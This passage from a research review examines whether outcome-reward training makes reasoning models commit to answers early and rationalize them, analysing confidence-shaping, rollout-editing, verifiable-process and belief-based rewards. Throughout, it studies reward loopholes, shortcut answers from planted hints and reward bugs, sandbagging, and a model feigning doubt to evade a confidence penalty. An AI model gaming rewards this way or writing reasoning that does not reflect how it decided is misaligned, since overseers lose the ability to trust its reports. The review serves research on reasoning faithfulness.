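The other remedy, which needs no expert solutions, adds either CIR, measured at ten points in the text, or SR to the outcome reward. Rewarding one generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same. The improvement in the unrewarded measure is the more convincing result, since training on a score usually raises that score. The researchers worried that a model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when they removed paraphrases of the question before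 scoring.

A reward for CIR is nearly the reverse of CoVo's, because it is higher when belief in the final answer stays low until late. It too has a loophole, since a model could earn it by answering badly whenever its reasoning is cut off, even if it already knew the answer. A stronger test would be to change a step in the text and see whether the answer changes to match. Still, the result suggests that models can reach the same accuracy on these puzzles without settling early.

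### When outcome rewards bring out more reasoning

Outcome rewards can also have the opposite effect on a model that starts out writing too little. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode and a no-thinking mode. In no-thinking mode, the prompt already contains an empty reasoning block, so the model goes straight to its response. The researchers trained the models with GRPO in this mode only and tested them on 90 AIME problems.

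| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Words such as "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-thinking mode, before training | 17% | 2,700 | 1.3 |
| No-thinking mode, after training | 43% | 7,200 | 13.0 |
| Thinking mode, before training | 74% | 16,000–18,000 | 120–130 |

The model had started to reason at length in the response itself. Its activations also moved 56% of the way from the no-thinking mode toward the thinking mode, along the direction that separates the two.

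To test whether this shift caused the accuracy gain, Zhu and colleagues identified eight directions in activation space that distinguish the two modes. As the trained model generated responses, they replaced its activations along those directions with the original model's. Accuracy fell from 41% to 24%, which removed 75% of the gain from training, and responses shrank from 7,000 tokens to 4,200. As a control, they replaced activations along the eight other directions that varied most, which removed 22% of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from abilities the model already had in thinking mode.

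The GRPO signal itself favored this shift. Among answers to the same question, correct ones resembled thinking mode slightly more than wrong ones. A single update based on the advantages moved the activations toward thinking mode, but not when the advantages were shuffled within each group.

The study didn't measure how much each answer depended on its reasoning text. But at least some of the added reasoning was probably useful, because the replacement reduced both length and accuracy, and the original model did far better on these problems in thinking mode.

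### Checks before and after the answer

In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked at where in a response the additional text appears. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards for correctness and format, and identified the first sentence in each response at which a program could extract the correct answer. As accuracy rose, words related to checking became more common both before and after that sentence.

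Checks before the answer may have helped the model find it, while later ones are more likely to be redundant, though Wei and colleagues don't assume all of them are. Keyword counts can't show whether a particular check could have changed the answer.

GRPO treats all tokens in a response equally, so text written after the solution shares the credit for it. This could explain why both kinds of checking increased. Early in training, successful responses already repeated their final answer slightly more often than unsuccessful ones to the same question, so the update could reinforce repetition that hadn't contributed to the success.

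To remedy this, the researchers edit successful responses during training. They look for a point soon after the correct answer appears where the model can finish with that answer, then delete the rest of the reasoning. An edited response scores 1, an unedited correct one 0, and a wrong one −1. In a group with two correct responses and their two edited versions, the edited ones get an advantage of +1 and the originals −1. To avoid penalizing the solution, they ignore the part of each original that also appears in its edited version. Wei and colleagues report that this shortened the reasoning, mainly after the answer, while preserving performance.

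The rule could still favor deciding first in some cases. If a response opens with a lucky guess and then derives the answer properly, the edit might keep the guess and delete the derivation. Wei and colleagues require the answer to be correct, but they don't require the text before it to justify that answer.

### How useful and inert text can grow together

These findings are compatible. Suppose that before training, a model writes 10 sentences working on a problem and 2 checking the answer. After training, it writes 16 sentences working on the problem, including some useful checks, and 12 confirming the answer. The model now writes more sentences before settling on an answer, but it settles 57% of the way through the response instead of 83%. If its belief in the answer is 10% during the work and 99% afterward, CIR falls from 0.60 to 0.41, even though the work matters to the answer as much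 as before.

A falling score can therefore mean that the model wrote a smaller amount of useful text or that it added more useless text afterward. Yu and colleagues' results look more like the first case, since low scores went with short texts, and Wei and colleagues' results look more like the second. To tell the two apart, researchers need to report both the number and the share of tokens that come before the answer becomes stable.

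The effect also depends on the task. An outcome reward does little to keep a model reasoning on puzzles it can learn to answer directly. On AIME problems, where the Qwen3 models do much worse without long reasoning, the same kind of reward favors longer reasoning.

### A decision that forms late

In *Why2Speak*, outcome training apparently did not change when the model made its decision. The model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Both before and after GRPO training on correct decisions, probes found little sign of the decision until the model had written its reasoning. By contrast, in a version fine-tuned to give only the decision, a probe could predict the decision before the model wrote any text, with an AUC of 0.997.

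However, this is weak evidence that outcome rewards don't cause early commitment, because the training had little chance to change the model. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all the sampled decisions received the same reward, so their advantages were zero.

The study also examined the reasons the model gave, such as correcting a factual error or defining a concept. In the untrained model, activations matched the stated reason better at the end of the reasoning than at the start, which suggests that the model formed its explanation while reasoning. The paper extends this conclusion to the trained models, but its figures for the model trained only on correct decisions don't support it. In the 84 cases where the stated reason differed from the reference label, a probe matched the stated reason 51% of the time both before and after the reasoning. Neither result was statistically significant,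 and two human annotators agreed on the type of reason only 38% of the time, so the question remains open.

A better-controlled experiment tested whether the reasoning influenced the decision. Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of the untrained model's decisions. That figure alone would be misleading, because this model speaks almost every time if it can't reason at all. The researchers therefore also replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, which changed 40.3% of decisions. The 12.6-point difference measures the influence of the first half's content.

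They then tried to increase this influence with a 30% bonus for correct decisions that changed when the reasoning was cut short. The table shows the same difference, in percentage points, after three training runs with each reward.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 |
| With the bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 |

The bonus seems to help in the first runs but hurt in the third. All six results are below the untrained model's 12.6, which suggests that training may have weakened the influence of the text, but the runs vary too much to be sure. Small differences between any two rewards are also uncertain when each reward was tested in only one training run. This uncertainty affects the overall pattern in Yu and colleagues' study, which covers 40 tasks, less than the result on any one task.

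### Rewarding true statements

One way to tie reasoning to the answer is to reward statements that a program can check. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, do this for chess with verifiable process supervision (VPS). They first train a model on 10,000 synthetic analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis covers several candidate moves, stating whether each move captures a piece or gives check, how play might continue, and how likely the player is to win. During reinforcement learning, a program checks these claims against the rules of chess and the output of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The model earns rewards for accurate claims, for a good final move, and for choosing the move that its own analysis rates most likely to win. As training goes on, claims the model finds harder get more weight.

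| Model and training | Best move found | Error in stated winning chances | Final move fits the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Then outcome reward | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Then VPS | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| Then outcome reward | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
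| Then VPS | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

Outcome training more than doubled the share of best moves but made the analysis much worse. Kim and colleagues conclude that the Llama model contradicted its own analysis nearly 70% of the time. In some of those cases, the model probably didn't state a winning chance, which the scoring counts as an error of 100 points. A 4-billion-parameter model found the best move 54.6% of the time, even though its average error reached 100 points and none of its final moves fit its analysis. That model had most likely stopped stating winning chances altogether, much as some of Yu and colleagues' models stopped writing useful steps.

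The results on grade-school mathematics were similar. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, outcome training and VPS reached almost the same accuracy, 76.0% and 76.3%. But the final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning only 62.1% of the time after outcome training, compared with 88.9% after VPS.

A rationalizing model could still earn the VPS reward by choosing a move immediately, describing it accurately, and assigning it the highest estimated chance of winning. The program checks whether the claims are true and consistent, not whether the model made them before choosing. But rationalizing would be harder than under CoVo, because the model would have to support its choice with correct facts about the alternatives.

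Kim and colleagues also tested whether the final move depended on the written analysis by changing the ranking of the stated winning chances. The move changed in 93.6% of positions after VPS, compared with 41.5% after outcome training. So the VPS model did use its written analysis, but it might have favored a move from the start, given it the highest number, and then read the choice back from the text. The stated chances were still off by more than 20 points on average, so the model could have set them to fit a move it already favored.

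### Rewarding text that supports the right answer

*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (Sun, Kao and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own probabilities instead of an outside engine. Its method, RITA, is for models that are given an image and a request, such as to find something that can hold soapy water, and draw a box around a suitable object. The usual outcome reward is the overlap between this box and the correct one, scored from 0 to 1. Because this reward depends only on the box, the model can earn it while reasoning about the wrong object.

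RITA adds a *thinking reward*, the average probability the model assigns to the reference answer's tokens after reasoning. This is a form of correct-answer belief, measured once at the end. A *consistency reward* multiplies the thinking reward by the overlap minus 0.1. The invented examples below leave out a small reward for correct formatting.

| Reasoning supports | Box | Thinking reward | Overlap | Consistency reward | Total |
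|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right object | Right | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 2.33 |
| Wrong object | Right | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 1.31 |
| Right object | Wrong | 0.9 | 0 | −0.09 | 0.81 |

If the reward measured only overlap, the first two responses would score the same. RITA gives them clearly different rewards, but it penalizes good reasoning followed by a wrong boxed answer by at most a tenth of the thinking reward.

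With a 3-billion-parameter model, RITA raised the share of correctly identified objects from 83.7% to 86.6% on ordinary requests and from 71.5% to 75.0% on unusual ones, compared with training on overlap and format. But Sun and colleagues measured this using only the object label in the final answer, so the improvement doesn't directly show that the reasoning and the answer agree more often.

The same problem affects their evidence of "thinking drift". In a related method trained on overlap, 15.8% of the newly correct boxes had the wrong label, compared with 6.5% of the correct boxes before training. But the model had previously gotten those images wrong, so they were probably harder to label anyway. Among all correct boxes, the share with a wrong label rose only from 6.5% to 7.9% after training.

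A rationalizing model could earn RITA's full reward more easily than VPS's. If it recognizes the bucket immediately, it can name it in the first sentence and use the rest of the text to defend it. The probability of the reference answer will be high at the end, and RITA's reward doesn't depend on when it became high or whether the supporting claims are true.

Sun and colleagues compared a thinking reward based on the probability of the model's own answer with one based on the probability of the reference answer. Relative to no thinking reward, the share of correctly identified objects fell by 0.6 points with the first and rose by 1.4 points with the second. They explain that after a model has reasoned, its confidence in its own answer mostly reflects agreement with that reasoning, so rewarding that confidence also rewards confident mistakes. The result supports tracking the correct answer,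 but the differences are about 30 and 70 of 5,000 test images, small enough that variation between training runs could account for them.

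## Experiments that reward or penalize early confidence

Gai and colleagues based their training reward on the timing of belief, penalizing early belief in the correct answer in most runs and rewarding it in a few. Those few runs come closest to directly testing whether rewarding early belief harms reasoning. The rest of the study is the main evidence that early commitment and flawed reasoning occur together.

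### Sorting responses by their belief curves

The researchers measure the model's belief in its own answer at eleven points in each response, then compute the Spearman rank correlation between belief and position. The correlation is 1 if belief rises from each point to the next, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no trend. Responses below 0.4 count as *premature*, and those at 0.4 or above count as *progressive*.

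This correlation depends only on the order of the values, not on how high they are. The invented curves below illustrate the possible consequences.

| Own-answer belief at the eleven points | Correlation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly from 0% to 100% | 1.00 | Progressive |
| Rises evenly from 90% to 100% | 1.00 | Progressive |
| 20% at the start, 100% at every later point | 0.50 | Progressive |
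| 20% at every point except the last, then 100% | 0.50 | Progressive |
| 60, 20, 70, 30, 50, 20, 60, 30, 40, 50, 100% | 0.18 | Premature |

The response in the second row counts as progressive, even though the model's confidence is very high before it writes anything. The premature group can contain responses in which confidence did not stabilize early, such as the one in the last row, where it fluctuates until the end.

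### The flaw audit

o3-mini looked for flaws by splitting each response into single statements and checking each one against the question and the earlier statements. It flagged misreadings, contradictions, unsupported conclusions, overlooked evidence, and final answers that went against the reasoning. The responses came from two 32-billion-parameter models, one trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Questions | Flaws per response, premature | Flaws per response, progressive | Share with a flaw, premature | Share with a flaw, progressive |
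|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.47 | 0.17 | 40.0% | 16.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 2.78 | 2.50 | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| Law school admission test | 5.84 | 4.36 | about 94% | about 94% |
| Murder mysteries and similar puzzles | 1.14 | 1.05 | 66.1% | 63.3% |

The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning. One question asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The model reasoned that murder leads to jail and does not prevent it, then chose "go to jail".

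Wrong answers usually come with flawed reasoning, so the premature group might have more flaws only because it has more wrong answers. Gai and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with correct answers only. They report percentages without counts, but the following reconstructed counts fit the percentages for the commonsense questions at several thresholds.

| Commonsense responses | Premature | Progressive |
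|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 of 30 | 146 of 167 |
| Correct, with a flaw | 2 of 20 | 7 of 146 |
| Wrong, with a flaw | 10 of 10 | 20 of 21 |

By these counts, accuracy explains most of the gap. If the premature group had been as accurate as the progressive one, about 21% of its responses would have had a flaw instead of 40%. Among correct answers, 10.0% of premature responses and 4.8% of progressive ones were flawed, but the premature figure represents only two responses. The researchers highlight the result at a threshold of 0.5, where these rates are 12.5% and 3.7%. At 0.8, they are 5.8% and 4.8%.

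Among correct answers to the science questions, the gap was 71.4% against 56.8% at the default threshold but only 64.5% against 61.0% at a threshold of 0.5. When DeepSeek-R1 was the auditor, the commonsense gap shrank to 30.0% against 20.4%, and DeepSeek-R1 found a flaw in every response to the murder mysteries and similar puzzles. Early commitment is therefore probably associated with bad reasoning, but among correct answers the association is much weaker than the headline figure of 2.8 times as many flaws.

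### Two failures on Countdown

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on Countdown, where a typical problem is to make 936 from 467, 55 and 524 (one solution is 467 + 524 − 55). Here they tracked the model's belief in the correct answer during training, rather than its belief in its own answer.

Some saved versions of the model no longer wrote out their reasoning. Given the numbers 261, 278, 194 and 229 and a target of 406, one wrote only the equation 261 + 278 − 229 + 194 = 406. The left side equals 504. The researchers took a version like this, added "Please verbalize your thinking process" to the prompt, and compared it with a version that normally wrote out its reasoning.

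| 100 Countdown problems | Reasoning had vanished, then forced | Normally wrote reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59% | 98% |
| Flaws found | 169 | 2 |
| Average rank correlation | 0.11 | 0.62 |

Gai and colleagues conclude that the text the model was forced to write had no connection to how it reached its answers. That may be right, but the instruction also made the model produce a kind of writing it had stopped producing, which could by itself lead to bad reasoning and bad answers. The disappearance of the written reasoning is good evidence that outcome training can make a model stop showing its work. It isn't rationalization, because the model was no longer writing anything to justify its answers.

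The other case involved long, flawed responses. At a threshold of 0.5, 31 of 83 premature responses had a flaw, compared with 2 of 17 progressive ones. This comparison is biased, because a model that never finds the solution has a flat curve near zero, which counts as premature. Among correct responses, 13.3% of premature ones and 6.2% of progressive ones had a flaw, and the second figure is consistent with one flawed response out of 16.

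The researchers also conclude that outcome training *amplifies* premature confidence. These two cases show that premature confidence can be present during training, but neither includes measurements of the same model before and after training.

### A reward that peaks at a sudden jump

The training method, *progressive confidence shaping*, measures belief in the correct answer at six points, from 0% to 100% of the reasoning. It then subtracts the following penalty from the GRPO advantage of every token:

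penalty = η (0.5*c*₀ + 0.3*c*₂₀ + 0.1*c*₄₀ − 0.1*c*₆₀ − 0.3*c*₈₀ − 0.5*c*₁₀₀)

Here *c*₂₀ is the belief after 20% of the reasoning, and η sets the strength of the penalty. Early belief increases the penalty and late belief reduces it. When the penalty is negative, subtracting it gives the response a bonus. The table shows that bonus for η = 1.

| Belief in the correct answer | Bonus |
|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 0 |
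| 0 throughout | 0 |
| Even rise from 0 to 1 | 0.70 |
| Jump from 0 to 1 just after the start | 0.50 |
| Jump from 0 to 1 halfway | 0.90 |
| Jump from 0 to 1 at the very end | 0.50 |

For the even rise, the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.70. Despite the method's name, the highest possible bonus goes to a sudden jump in the middle rather than gradual growth. This may suit real models, since Scalena and colleagues found that belief usually jumps at a single sentence.

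A model that is certain of the correct answer throughout gets the same bonus as one that never finds it, so any difference between them has to come from the outcome reward.

The six points are fractions of the total length, so a model can move the jump without changing when it solves the problem. Suppose it finds the answer after 100 tokens and then writes 400 more. The jump comes after a fifth of the text, and the bonus is 0.50. If the model cuts the later text to 100 tokens, the jump falls in the middle and the bonus rises to 0.90. It could also get 0.90 by keeping all 400 later tokens and adding 300 tokens of padding at the beginning.

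*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) uses a related penalty equal to the share of a response that comes after the first correct answer. In this example, that share is 80% at first and 50% after either change. The penalty discourages a model from stating the answer and then defending it, but the model can also lower the penalty by padding the beginning of its response.

### What the training changed

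The table compares ordinary GRPO to shaping. SciQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions, and the mathematics problems are ones the untrained model solved less than 40% of the time.

| Task | Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, easy | Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Countdown, hard | Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| SciQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 72.6% |
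| SciQA | Qwen3-4B | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| SciQA | Qwen3-8B | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Hard mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2% | 35.1% |

The share of correct responses with a flaw also fell, from 23.5% to 9.2% on hard Countdown, from 11.2% to 3.1% on easy Countdown, and from 58.3% to 43.4% with the smallest model on SciQA. This is better evidence than the audit of untrained models, because the researchers changed the reward and the quality of the reasoning changed with it.

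The timing of belief also changed. On hard Countdown, the average bonus, before multiplying by η, rose from 0.018 to 0.298. Part of this rise comes from higher accuracy, since a response that never finds the answer earns almost no bonus. Dividing by accuracy gives a rough bonus per correct response, which rose from 0.09 to 0.49 on hard Countdown and from 0.35 to 0.55 on easy Countdown. So rewarding the shape of the belief curve can change that shape, at least in this direction.

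Part of the 42-point gain on hard Countdown may come from avoiding a training run that got stuck. The GRPO model solved only 24.0% of the problems even with 128 attempts at each, so its attempts must have been nearly all alike. The paper's appendix also reports an accuracy of about 30% for ordinary GRPO in this setting, not 19.1%.

Shaping could prevent this for reasons that have little to do with early confidence. When all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, the model can learn only from the shaping term, which credits a failed attempt if the correct answer became likely partway through. To test this, the researchers applied shaping only to correct responses. Accuracy still rose by 24.0 points, so credit for failed attempts might account for the other 18. The researchers attribute the 24 points to penalizing early confidence. This is the best evidence for their explanation, although the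 shaping term also adds a small bonus to most correct answers, because belief in the correct answer is usually high by the end.

The reward strength η was 0.01 on hard Countdown, which limits the bonus to 0.009. It was 0.1 on easy Countdown and between 0.5 and 1.0 elsewhere. The weights were the same throughout.

Results on competition mathematics are less certain. With 64 attempts per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 13 of 30 problems on AIME 2025, up from 11, and 5 of 30 on HMMT, up from 3. The researchers had also used HMMT scores to choose which saved version of the model to evaluate.

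They then tested whether the models were more open about outside influences. They added misleading hints to mathematics problems and searched the reasoning for phrases such as "professor" or "expected answer". The share of responses that mentioned the hint rose from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME problems and from 5.4% to 8.2% on a harder version of GSM8K. The search shows only whether a response mentioned the hint, not whether the model followed it. None of these experiments changed a step in the reasoning to see whether the answer changed too, so they don't directly test for rationalization.

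### Runs that reward early belief

Setting η to a negative number reverses the shaping and rewards early belief. Gai and colleagues compared the accuracy of models trained on four Countdown tasks with η at −1.0 and at +1.0. They chart the gaps but give no figures for them in the text. The gap widened as the tasks got harder, then narrowed on the most difficult ones, where the models failed with either reward. Gai and colleagues report no audit of flaws for these runs, so the results don't show whether rewarding early belief made the reasoning worse.

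The gap is also hard to interpret because it is the difference between rewarding early belief and penalizing it. It could arise because the reward did harm or because the penalty helped. Separating these effects would require comparing each method with ordinary GRPO on the same tasks.

A further problem is that reversing the weights does more than reward early belief. It also penalizes *late* belief in the correct answer.

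| Belief in the correct answer | Reward with η = −1 |
|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 0 |
| 0 throughout | 0 |
| Even rise from 0 to 1 | −0.70 |
| Jump from 0 to 1 halfway | −0.90 |
| 1 for the first half, then 0 | +0.90 |

The highest reward goes to a model that starts out confident in the right answer and then abandons it. A model gets 0 if it is certain of the same answer throughout, whether that answer is right or wrong. The outcome reward counteracts this, but not always enough. If seven of eight attempts are correct, GRPO gives each correct one an advantage of +0.38. A correct attempt that found the answer halfway through would have a total of 0.38 − 0.90 = −0.52, and the update would make that solution less likely.

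So these models might have lost accuracy because training discouraged them from working out answers, or because it encouraged them to drop correct ones. Neither is the same as learning to keep a first guess and defend it. A cleaner experiment would reward a model for believing early in its own answer, without penalizing later belief. It would also change steps in the model's written reasoning, both before and after training, to see whether its answers still depend on them.

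### Hard problems and larger models

The researchers use the reversed runs to explain why early confidence persists on hard problems, where one would expect training to discourage it because a first guess is rarely right. They propose that two factors determine whether it persists. *Reasoning utility* is how much more accurate a model is when its belief grows gradually, which they estimate from the gap between η = +1 and η = −1. *Reasoning accessibility* is how often the model produces gradually rising belief early in training. If it rarely does, GRPO has little to reinforce, however useful such reasoning would be.

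Two pairs of Countdown tasks support this. The task with higher accessibility ended with less early confidence in the pair with similar utility, as did the task with higher utility in the pair with similar accessibility. The idea also fits Yu and colleagues' finding that imitating a few good solutions before training made a model's reasoning matter more. But accessibility is measured with belief in the correct answer, so a model that seldom solves a task will score low on it however it reasons. Low accessibility on hard tasks may therefore partly reflect low accuracy.

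Among untrained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of responses to chemistry questions that showed high early confidence also increased with model size. This held when the researchers counted only correct answers. After GRPO, the average penalty, excluding η, increased with model size too.

| Task | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQA | −0.033 | −0.012 | +0.031 |
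| Hard mathematics | −0.52 | −0.49 | −0.46 |

The task mattered far more than model size. Belief hardly rose during the reasoning on SciQA, but it rose a lot on hard mathematics, even in the largest model. The trend with size could mean that larger models rationalize more, or only that they know more answers in advance. Gai and colleagues also report that larger models benefit more from shaping, but the gains on SciQA did not rise steadily with size (4.1, 2.9 and 5.8 points).

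### Early confidence in known shortcuts

No one appears to have independently replicated the training results yet. The closest support comes from *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers created cases where they could tell that a model's answer hadn't come from its reasoning. In one, the prompt attributed the correct answer to a Stanford professor. In another, they trained a model on problems whose index number was secretly the answer. In the third, the training program also accepted any answer divisible by 5. A response counted as a *shortcut* if its answer passed with the hint or loophole in place but failed without it.

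The researchers' framework, ConfLens, measures confidence after each step and computes the area under the confidence curve. Shortcut responses tended to have high confidence early, while confidence in honest responses grew more gradually. The next table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) for using this area to distinguish the two on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-3B.

| How they measured confidence | Professor's hint | Hidden index | Divisible by 5 |
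|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 |
| Agreement among eight sampled answers | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| Certainty about the answer's first token | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 |
| Model's own estimate that it would pass | 0.283 | 0.437 | 0.467 |

The definition of a shortcut doesn't depend on belief curves or a judge's opinion of the text, so this is good evidence that early confidence can be a sign that an answer didn't come from the reasoning. GPT-4o, which read only the text, was worse at spotting shortcuts in all three cases.

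The second and third cases show that an outcome reward can produce early confidence when training offers an easy way to get the answer. They don't show that early confidence usually means a shortcut, because the mathematics problems were difficult for a small model, which was unlikely to have the answer in advance. The study also didn't reward any model for confidence.

The 0.100 in the first row also matters for the shaping reward, which relies on belief in the correct answer. When the loophole favored wrong answers, that measure pointed the wrong way, because a model that was sure of a wrong multiple of 5 had little belief in the correct answer. Shaping would give such a response almost no penalty, so it can't discourage early commitment to a wrong answer.

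Zhang and colleagues (ConfLens) also used early confidence to influence scoring. When they detected a probable shortcut, they added a sentence to the response warning that the response probably didn't match how the model had decided. Two existing reward models then accepted fewer shortcut responses while staying about as accurate. Nobody trained a model on those scores, so their effect on a model's reasoning is unknown.

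### Why early convergence also marks correct answers

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) found in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* that correct reasoning often reaches a confident answer early, which matches what Zhang and colleagues found in the CoVo study. Incorrect reasoning tended to run long.

A model that commits to an answer early can still reason badly, partly because a correct answer doesn't guarantee a sound argument. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on problems with 23 operations.

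But this can't be the whole explanation, because the two studies still seem to disagree on correctness alone. By the reconstructed counts, premature responses to commonsense questions were correct 67% of the time, and progressive ones 87%.

The way they sort responses could account for much of that. CoVo describes incorrect responses as fluctuating and converging late. A fluctuating curve has a low rank correlation, so Gai and colleagues would put it in the premature group with responses that were confident from the start. Wrong answers could then be volatile in both studies but labeled late in one and premature in the other. Plotting the premature group's curves separately for right and wrong answers would settle this.

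CoVo's analysis also differs in its choice of questions, because it leaves out those on which all of a model's responses agree. The invented figures below show how question difficulty alone can make early commitment look good.

| Questions | Early commitment, correct | Late commitment, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All | 76 of 100 (76%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

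Early commitment is associated with more correct answers overall, because models mostly commit early on easy questions, but with fewer correct answers within each level of difficulty. Neither study reports the comparison within a single question, which is the one that matters for GRPO.

Questions with many valid answers are also a different case from those with only one. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and Qin (2026) found that models with short reasoning were overconfident on problems with several solutions, and that longer reasoning reduced this overconfidence. They suggest this happens because reasoning converges too soon on a few lines of thought, though they call their evidence preliminary.

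Both studies measured belief in the model's own answer on the commonsense questions, so a difference in whose answer the curve tracks can't explain their conflicting results there. That difference does matter for training. CoVo rewards early belief in the model's own answer, while shaping penalizes early belief in the correct one, and both improved accuracy over the untrained or ordinary GRPO models. These results are less contradictory than they sound because both methods reward correctness. CoVo does so indirectly, since answers that a model favors early are often right, while shaping does so directly by giving the largest bonuses only to responses that end with high belief in the correct answer.

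CoVo's approach is riskier where models settle early on wrong answers. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, a 7-billion-parameter model had settled on its wrong option by the midpoint in 33.8% of its errors on questions about images. In most errors it settled later, as CoVo's researchers would expect, but a reward for early belief in the model's own final answer would favor the other third.

### Could a model learn to feign doubt?

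A penalty for early confidence has its own loophole. A model might compute the answer immediately but show low confidence whenever someone measures its belief. It would then avoid the penalty without using its reasoning any more than before.

Suppose a model answering the earlier question about multiples of 3 and 5 starts out 90% sure of the correct answer, 467. If its belief stays at 90% for the first half of the reasoning and then rises to 100%, the bonus is 0.09. Now suppose the model first writes that the answer seems to be 533, and corrects itself halfway. Forced answers at the 20% and 40% points would probably copy the 533, so belief in 467 would drop to about zero there before rising to 100%. This unnecessary error would raise the bonus to 0.45, five times as much.

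The training could reinforce this. The shaping term changes only the probability of the reasoning text. The forced answers receive no update, so the model isn't directly rewarded for answering badly when interrupted. But any text that leads to bad early answers and good late ones becomes more likely. The text can't affect the belief at the first point, which comes before any text, so all eight responses to a question start from the same belief.

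Nothing in the results suggests that the model was pretending to be unsure on a large scale. Pretending should not make a model more accurate, and the gains on hard Countdown were large. The fall in flaws is weaker evidence, because trying a combination of numbers and rejecting it is normal on Countdown, and an auditor would have no reason to flag that even if the model was only pretending to consider the combination.

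On mathematics, ConfLens found that models taking shortcuts usually estimated a *lower* chance of passing than models that reasoned honestly, even though their sampled answers were already more settled. ConfLens compares this to sandbagging, or deliberately performing or reporting below one's ability. A simpler explanation is that the models had good reason to doubt answers they hadn't worked out. No one had rewarded these models for seeming unsure, so the result doesn't show what such a reward would teach.

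Researchers could check for feigned doubt by forcing answers with a wording that training never used. Mo and colleagues suggest comparing two wordings, but they haven't tested this as a remedy. The check would catch a model that had learned to respond badly to one particular prompt, but not one that wrote a misleading guess into its reasoning. To catch the latter, researchers could delete the early guess and measure belief again, or train a probe on the model's activations. If deleting the guess of 533 restored the model's belief in 467, the model had probably known the answer all along.

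## Agents that answer before the evidence is in

On a mathematics problem, researchers can measure how sure a model is of an answer, but they have no agreed way to say how sure it should be. That is easier to work out when the model has to gather evidence by acting. If a simulator is programmed with every possible answer and what each action would reveal, it can calculate the exact probability of each answer given what the model has seen so far. These probabilities are the *exact posterior*. If the model answers while more than one answer is still possible under the posterior, it has answered too early, and researchers can detect this without interpreting its text.

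Sin and colleagues turned the exact posterior into a training reward. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs, or RLVB.

### Two cups left

In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts one cup at a time until it decides to answer. Before each action, it writes a *belief line* that lists the answers it still considers possible. Suppose it has found a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3, so cups 2 and 4 are equally likely. The table gives the scores for four possible next turns.

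| Belief line | Action | Outcome reward | Judge's score for the belief | Posterior score for the action | Posterior score for the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups 2 and 4 | Lift cup 2 | Comes later | 1/2 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| All cups | Lift cup 2 | Comes later | 1/4 | 0.00 | −2.64 |
| Cups 2 and 4 | Answer cup 4 | 1 or 0 | 1/2 | −7.42 | −0.07 |
| Cup 4 | Answer cup 4 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | −7.42 | −9.92 |

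If the cylinder is under cup 4, the guess gets the full outcome reward. A judge that knows the answer and counts true claims gives full marks to the line that names only cup 4, but half marks to the accurate line that names both cups.

The posterior scores are the same wherever the cylinder is. Lifting cup 2 scores 0.00 and guessing scores −7.42. If the belief is also scored, an agent with an accurate belief line gets −0.07 for lifting and −7.49 for guessing. The main version of RLVB scores only the action.

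On average, an outcome reward also favors another lift. An agent that guesses between two cups is right half the time, while one that lifts either cup first can always be right. But each update uses only a few episodes. Suppose that in a group of four, the agent guesses in two episodes and is right in one, then lifts another cup in the other two and answers both correctly. GRPO gives the correct guess an advantage of +0.58, the same as the episodes with another lift, and the wrong guess −1.73. The first two lifts are identical in both guessing episodes, but they get credit in one and blame in the other.

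### The posterior teacher

To score an action, RLVB uses a *posterior teacher*, a program that chooses actions from the exact posterior alone. The value of an answer is the logarithm of its chance of being right. The value of a step is the average value of the situations it could lead to. In the cups task, each step also multiplies the final reward by 0.98. With two cups left, the values are

answer now: log 0.5 = −0.693

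lift one of the two cups, then answer: log 0.98 = −0.020

The teacher answers with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ / 0.1))

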